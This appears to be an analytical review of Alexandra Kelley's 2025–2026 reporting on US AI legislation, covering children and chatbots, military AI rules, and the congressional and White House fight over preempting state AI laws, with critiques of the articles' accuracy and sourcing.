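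Kelley's 2025 Government Executive article, *Democrats bring back AI civil rights bill*, quoted two of the bill's sponsors, Senator Ed Markey of Massachusetts and Representative Yvette Clarke of New York. All five sponsors it named were Democrats, and Republicans controlled both chambers of Congress. The article reported that the 2024 version had never left committee, but didn't directly discuss the new bill's chances. The new House version went to two committees on December 2, 2025, and LegiScan's *US HB6356* still lists it as pending.

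Markey has also tried to change how the government itself uses AI. Another of his bills would require every agency that uses AI to have a civil rights office, and Briefly's *Tech Bills of the Week* noted that members had already introduced it twice. Kelley also reported that Markey and Schumer had asked the White House budget office for guidance and new structures to prevent discrimination. The executive branch could make some of those changes without a new law, but a later administration could reverse them.

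### Children and chatbots

In September 2025, a subcommittee of the House Energy and Commerce Committee heard testimony on AI in mental health care. Kelley covered the hearing in Route Fifty's *Psychology experts call for AI age controls and chatbot tailoring* (2025). The only witness she named was C. Vaile Wright, senior director of health care innovation at the American Psychological Association (APA).

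Wright did not want to keep children away from AI altogether, saying, "It's not an all good or an all bad thing." She mainly argued that systems developed for adults can harm children, who develop differently, and that even children of the same age differ in temperament and upbringing. She cited several new studies of teenagers who used chatbots, some of them outside clinical care, and said the dangers were greatest for those who didn't understand what the chatbots were designed to do. The article did not name the studies or give their results, so readers could not judge how strong the evidence was.

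Wright asked for chatbots suited to each user's age and needs, better age checks, and designs with goals beyond engagement. She also wanted audits, public reporting on suicides among users, and a ban on chatbots calling themselves licensed professionals. She said clinicians should learn how to evaluate these tools and ask patients about their use of AI.

The article reported no disagreement. It mentioned the other witnesses only when describing a discussion about including clinicians in talks on regulation. The only other person it quoted, from the Parents Television and Media Council, also called for stricter safeguards in a written statement. No AI company responded, and nobody raised the problem that tailoring a chatbot to each child would require the company to collect more information about that child.

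On September 16, the APA's chief of psychology, Prinstein (2025), also testified about the group's concerns over young people and chatbots before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee led by Hawley.

Some of the bills that followed were stricter than Wright's proposals. Nextgov/FCW's April 2026 column reported that Blake Moore, a Utah Republican, wanted to ban toys that contain AI chatbots. The CHATBOT Act, from Cruz and Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, is closer to Wright's approach. It would make companies offer family accounts that let parents control how children use chatbots. Axios' *Congress ramps up bipartisan AI efforts* (2026) called it an early test of whether Congress could write rules that survive free speech challenges, which have stopped many state laws on children's online safety.

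### Military use

In March 2026, Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, said he was working on rules for military AI that could go into the annual defense bill. The Pentagon was then in a dispute with Anthropic, which had refused to loosen its restrictions on surveillance of US citizens and on autonomous lethal weapons. Alexandra Kelley's *Senator eyes updating NDAA with AI use guidance* (Government Executive, 2026) quoted only the senator, who wanted standards but accepted that combat would sometimes require exceptions to human control.

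The article said the senator might update the bill for fiscal year 2026, and MeriTalk gave the same year, but that bill had already become law. NOTUS's *Lawmakers Move to Draw Red Lines Around the Pentagon’s Use of AI* made clear that lawmakers were preparing the 2027 bill.

In June, the Senate Armed Services Committee adopted the senator's amendment and approved the defense bill 18 to 9. The amendment would write into law a 2023 Pentagon directive that requires human oversight of autonomous weapons, Small Wars Journal reported. Days earlier, President Trump had ordered the Pentagon to revise that directive within 90 days and remove barriers to rapid use of AI. The senator voted against the full bill, citing its $1.15 trillion cost.

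According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, the committee left out a ban on using AI to target nuclear weapons, which Kirsten Gillibrand, a New York Democrat, had proposed in a separate bill.

### Effects on work, and a review of existing law

Kelley's article "Fed agencies told to track AI's impact on the workforce", in Government Executive's archive, reported that senators from both parties wanted the Labor Department, the Bureau of Labor Statistics and the Census Bureau to update their national surveys. "Told" is too strong, since the senators were only asking, according to the summary below the headline, and a group of senators cannot order an agency to change a survey.

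Obernolte and Sara Jacobs proposed a commission to study AI's effects on the economy and recommend policies, with a matching bill in the Senate. Other members wanted to act sooner. One edition of Nextgov/FCW's *Tech Bills of the Week* covered a proposed tax on large AI developers for layoffs caused by AI.

Obernolte and Brian Babin of Texas, who chairs the House science committee, sent the Republican request to the GAO on February 11, 2026. Kelley's article, Route Fifty's *Republican lawmakers ask GAO to review current AI regulatory landscape* (2026), quoted their letter and an earlier interview with Obernolte. It mentioned recommendations from congressional working groups only as examples of the many AI requirements already in place. But the letter, published by the House Science Committee (2026), quotes the House AI Task Force's call for a study of this kind. Readers of the article could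 miss that the two Republicans were following up on a bipartisan recommendation.

The GAO had already identified 94 AI requirements that applied across the federal government as of July 2025. The new review would be much broader, covering state laws and older laws that don't mention AI but could still apply to it.

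## How did Kelley report the fight over a federal ban on state AI laws?

In May 2025, House Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into their reconciliation bill. The Senate removed it on July 1, and supporters failed to get a similar measure into the defense bill that winter. President Trump then signed an order against state AI laws, and in 2026 members of both parties drafted national laws that would override some of them. Route Fifty's author archive lists eight articles on the dispute under Kelley's name between May 2025 and March 2026.

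### The House and Senate texts

The House text would have stopped states, cities and counties from enforcing laws that specifically target AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems, according to R Street Institute's *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium*. States could still have passed such laws. The bill exempted laws that make AI easier to deploy. It also exempted general laws that treat AI like comparable systems, so a state could have applied an ordinary fraud law to a chatbot. The version that passed the House also exempted laws with criminal penalties.

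Lawyers disagreed about which state laws the proposed moratorium would block. Cobun Zweifel-Keegan of the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP) thought it was aimed at laws like Colorado's AI Act, which singles out high-risk systems. But a lawyer named Pietragallo argued in IAPP's *Proposed federal moratorium on US state-level AI regulation passes House committee* that it would also stop Colorado from enforcing part of its privacy law against companies that denied consumers their right to opt out when AI was involved.

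The Senate version, led by Ted Cruz, made the moratorium a condition of federal funding because reconciliation provisions must affect the budget. A state could keep enforcing its AI laws if it was willing to risk the money. Cruz said the condition covered only $500 million in new funding, while Maria Cantwell said it put the government's whole $42 billion broadband program at risk. Many states could have turned down a share of the $500 million, but far fewer could have afforded to lose their broadband grants.

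At the end of June, Cruz and Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, worked out a five-year version of the ban. It exempted state laws on child safety, deceptive practices and people's voices and likenesses, but only if those laws put no "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. A company could have used that condition to challenge almost any of the exempted laws.

### McCormick's case for the moratorium

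Kelley's first article on the dispute, *Proposed moratorium on state-level AI regs aims to level the playing field* (Route Fifty, 2025), covered a talk Rich McCormick gave on May 21, hours before the House passed the bill. McCormick said a company that did well in one state would run into different rules in the next and end up in "regulatory purgatory". He wanted small developers to have the same chance as large ones.

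McCormick was confident that Congress would write national rules, but in the article he didn't say when. He told Kelley that much of the topic was "subjective" and that it was hard to write laws a judge or jury could interpret properly. Congress would face the same difficulty, so states might have had to wait a long time for federal rules.

The article also quoted a letter in which more than 140 consumer protection groups said that states were already acting against documented harms from AI. Zweifel-Keegan added that the effect on dozens of laws governing states' own use of AI was unclear, a useful point for Route Fifty's readers in state government. McCormick's argument was largely about small developers, but the article didn't quote any. It named GovExec as the host of the event but didn't mention that GovExec owns Route Fifty.

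### The 99–1 vote

Kelley reported the vote in Route Fifty's *Senate overwhelmingly passes amendment removing state AI moratorium*. She wrote that Blackburn had led the amendment after "unsuccessful negotiations" with Cruz over cutting the moratorium to five years. In fact, the two had reached an agreement on June 29, and Blackburn abandoned it the next day.

Blackburn opposed the moratorium, accepted a shorter one with exemptions, and then went back to opposing it. On June 18, she joined Cantwell and two state attorneys general at an online discussion of the moratorium's dangers, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*. GW Regulatory Studies Center (2025) also oversimplified this sequence, writing that she had first supported the moratorium and then reversed course, warning that it could weaken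 protections for children, creators and conservative groups. Kelley quoted Blackburn's statement that "the current language is not acceptable", which left room for her to accept different language later.

The committee's page, which gives Cantwell's side, differs from Kelley's article on who led the effort. It says Cantwell introduced the amendment with Ed Markey before introducing the same text with Blackburn, and it leaves out Blackburn's deal with Cruz. It also lists opponents whom Kelley's article didn't mention, including 17 Republican governors, 40 state attorneys general and the conservative Heritage Foundation. Their opposition helps explain why so many Republican senators were ready to drop a provision their party had written.

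The margin also exaggerates the opposition. Once the deal collapsed, Cruz himself voted to remove the moratorium, and only Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, voted to keep it. Kelley quoted Cruz defending the moratorium before the vote but didn't report how he voted. In the article, Markey and Alexandra Reeve Givens, head of the Center for Democracy and Technology, presented the result as a clear rejection of the policy.

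Some supporters kept pushing for the moratorium. Asked that July whether he would continue, McCormick answered "100%", according to Route Fifty's *Congress’ AI moratorium isn’t dead yet, Rep. McCormick says*. That article does not appear in Kelley's Route Fifty archive.

### Trump's order

Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* that by November, Republicans were again circulating language to stop states from enforcing their AI laws. The defense bill went ahead without that language. On December 8, Trump announced that he would act by executive order. Kelley covered the announcement in Route Fifty's *Trump plans to sign order preempting state AI laws* (2025). She attributed criticism of the plan to "industry groups", but the critics she quoted were from two advocacy groups, Demand Progress and the Alliance for Secure AI.

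Trump signed the order on December 11. Kelley's report, Route Fifty's *Trump signs order targeting ‘cumbersome’ state AI regulation* (2025), opened by saying that the order would "federally preempt" state rules. A president can't cancel state laws by executive order, and the rest of the article described less direct methods:

- The Commerce Department had 90 days to identify state laws that conflicted with the administration's AI policy.
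- The attorney general would set up a task force to challenge such laws.
- Commerce would deny some broadband money to states with "onerous" AI laws.
- Federal officials would consider a national disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws.
- White House advisers would draft a national law for Congress to consider.

The list of exempt subjects, which included child safety and states' own use of AI, applied only to the last item. Kelley's December article made this clear, but a later one described the subjects as exceptions to the order itself. The difference matters because the list wouldn't protect a state's child safety law from a federal lawsuit. The December article misstated one exemption as "permitting reform for data centers". The order exempted state laws on data center infrastructure but specifically excluded general permitting reforms from that exemption.

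Kelley quoted nobody on whether the order was legal. Government Technology's *Trump Signs Executive Order Reining in State AI Regulation* reported that experts considered it illegal and that it would withhold money Congress had approved. Kelley also named no state law as a target, whereas IAPP's *As US President Trump signs state AI executive order, legal questions remain* noted that the order used Colorado's AI Act as an example.

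### Obernolte's account of the moratorium

In February 2026, Jay Obernolte told a telecommunications industry conference that people had misunderstood the moratorium. According to Route Fifty's *AI moratorium was never a ‘long-term solution,’ lawmaker says*, he called it "a messaging amendment" that he and other supporters had never expected to get out of the House Energy and Commerce Committee. He said he was "flabbergasted" when it passed the House.

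That is hard to reconcile with what happened in 2025. Obernolte had helped draft the moratorium, and he defended it at the committee's markup as a response to the many AI bills in state legislatures. Zweifel-Keegan noted in *Policy analysis* that the committee published the language in its own proposed text before the markup, so it wasn't an amendment. Republicans had a majority on the committee, and a majority's own text usually survives. The detailed exemptions also suggest that someone was thinking about how the moratorium would work as law. None of this proves what Obernolte privately expected, particularly from the Senate, but it suggests a serious attempt to pass the measure more than an attempt to send a message.

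Obernolte's position on policy changed too. He said in February that Washington should "go first" and define what states may regulate, and he told Kelley that preemption and federal rules belonged in the same bill. The 2025 text would have stopped state enforcement without requiring Congress to replace it with anything. Kelley's article quoted only Obernolte. It described the Republican split over the moratorium but didn't mention his part in writing it.

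Soon afterwards, Kelley covered Spencer Cox, Utah's Republican governor. According to the summary in Route Fifty's archive, Cox saw the logic of Trump's plan for AI dominance but did not think it should come at the expense of state laws ensuring safety.

### The White House framework

The White House released the recommendations that Trump's order had called for on March 20, 2026. They asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to MLex's *White House publishes AI policy proposal for Congress* (2026). Kelley reported in Route Fifty's *White House releases regulatory vision for AI* (2026) that states would keep control of their own use of AI and of subjects they were better placed to govern. The White House wanted existing agencies to regulate AI in their own fields and opposed creating a new federal regulator.

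Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation objected that the plan would remove state laws while urging Congress not to create "open-ended" liability for harm to children. The plan did ask for some federal protections. The White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says AI services "must take measures to protect children", and Kelley's article listed stronger parental controls among the proposals.

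The article included a statement from five senior House Republicans but no response from Democrats or state officials. Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Irks State Lawmakers Fearing Weaker Rules* (2026) reported those reactions, such as criticism from lawmakers in states with leading AI laws, and said the plan would bring the federal government into conflict with both Republican-led and Democratic-led states.

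Four days later, senior Republicans said at a conference that child safety could be the basis for a national AI law. Kelley's *GOP policy leads highlight child safety as key step in national AI* (2026), in Route Fifty, cited a Washington Post report that they might revive the moratorium by attaching it to a child safety bill. Tony Samp, AI policy lead at the law firm DLA Piper, told Kelley that this would make the bill harder to pass. An unnamed industry source saw "no consensus around blanket preemption". That week, Axios' *White House AI rollout exposes widening rift* (2026) also found Republicans divided over how AI affected voters and children.

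The same article incorrectly said that Blackburn's 2025 amendment "would have placed" the moratorium on states. The amendment removed the moratorium, as Kelley had reported at the time.

### How well the arguments hold up

The table lists the people and groups quoted on each side in seven of Kelley's eight articles. The other is the article on Cox.

| Article | For limiting state AI laws | Against |
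|---|---|---|
| McCormick's talk, May 2025 | McCormick | Letter from consumer groups |
| Senate vote, July 2025 | Cruz | Blackburn, Markey, Center for Democracy and Technology |
| Planned order, December 2025 | Trump, R Street Institute | Demand Progress, Alliance for Secure AI |
| Signed order, December 2025 | International Center for Law & Economics, Information Technology Industry Council, NetChoice | Zoe Lofgren, Tech Oversight Project |
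| Obernolte's talk, February 2026 | Obernolte | – |
| White House framework, March 2026 | House Republican leaders, Business Software Alliance, NetChoice | Americans for Responsible Innovation |
| Republican plans, March 2026 | White House officials, Mike Johnson | – |

These seven articles quote no governor, state legislator or state attorney general, although those officials write and enforce the laws in question. The articles also quote no named AI developer, so trade groups and politicians describe the burden on companies.

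The argument about conflicting state rules is stronger as a complaint about cost than as a claim that companies can't comply. AI Frontiers, a publication that opposed the moratorium, knew of no clear case in which obeying one state's AI law meant breaking another's, but it accepted that differing rules raise costs, especially for small firms. In IAPP's *How proposed AI enforcement moratorium cuts into US state-level powers*, OpenAI lawyer Ben Rossen called the existing mix of state privacy laws "manageable" because the laws share many concepts. He doubted that AI laws would be as consistent and said states had considered more than 1,000 AI bills in six months. But most bills never become law, so that number is a poor measure of what companies have to do.

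Trump went further, claiming that companies would need "50 Approvals". Colorado's law, which had not yet taken effect in March 2026, requires notice when AI helps make important decisions about people, not approval to release a product. Kelley's article included the claim but did not compare it with any state law.

Competition with China came up repeatedly outside Kelley's articles. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said "It is pass/fail versus China" when Trump signed the order, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Signs Order Seeking to Limit State-Level AI Regulation*. In Kelley's articles, supporters more often spoke of a global race. None of the people quoted showed that a state law had delayed an American model or helped a foreign rival. Trump said the United States was already ahead, and it had gained that lead while states were passing AI laws. Future state laws could still slow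 companies down, depending on what they require.

Opponents had the better argument about the 2025 moratorium, because it offered no federal protection in return. R Street Institute classed it as express preemption, since its text explicitly barred states from enforcing certain laws. AI Frontiers called it a prohibition, because preemption normally replaces state rules with federal ones. Lawfare cited an open letter in which 62 legislators from 32 states stressed the importance of state laws in the absence of comprehensive federal rules. Some opponents exaggerated how much protection would disappear, since general consumer and civil rights laws would have survived in many cases. The opponents' argument gets weaker as the federal rules offered in exchange get stronger, and by 2026 Congress was debating that exchange.

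### National bills in 2026

Senator Marsha Blackburn proposed a national law of her own. Her office's *America Needs One Rulebook for Artificial Intelligence* lists supporters from the music and film industries, child safety groups and the Alliance for Secure AI, whose chief executive had condemned Trump's planned order in Kelley's article. Some opponents of the moratorium were evidently willing to accept national rules that protected people.

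On June 4, Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft called the Great American AI Act. Nextgov/FCW's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026) reported that large developers would have to publish safety plans and hire independent auditors. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation would get $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, and state attorneys general could ask to see the audits.

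The headline made the preemption sound broader than it was. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), the draft would block state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, meaning what a developer does before deployment. Under the draft, a state couldn't require its own safety tests before a model's release, but it could still regulate how chatbots interact with children. Nextgov/FCW didn't explain this limit. It quoted Carson's warning that states couldn't address "emerging AI harms", which was also too broad, although some harms begin with how a company builds its model.

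People who wanted stronger federal rules objected to the draft. The House Democratic Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy said it could not be a basis for "productive dialogue", and a safety group said in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Supporters repeated earlier arguments. In *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act*, from Representative Jay Obernolte's office, Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, warned of "falling behind China" because of 50 different state laws. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*, the audits and the shorter time limit were meant to make preemption politically workable, but the draft still faced "daunting odds".

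The narrower FRONTIER Act, which followed in July, was also meant to avoid a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance. By September, Senate negotiators were offering much more federal regulation in return for preemption. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that their draft would override state AI laws but also give AI companies a legal duty of care and let the government block unsafe models.

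Congress didn't act before the November elections. At the end of September, News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) reported that the only AI measure with a plausible chance of passing before the elections was a weak one on electricity costs. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) was still contesting Trump's approach, arguing that no president or agency could erase state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). In early December, a Utah lawmaker, a technology industry representative and a privacy advocate still disagreed about preemption at a panel, according to Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026).
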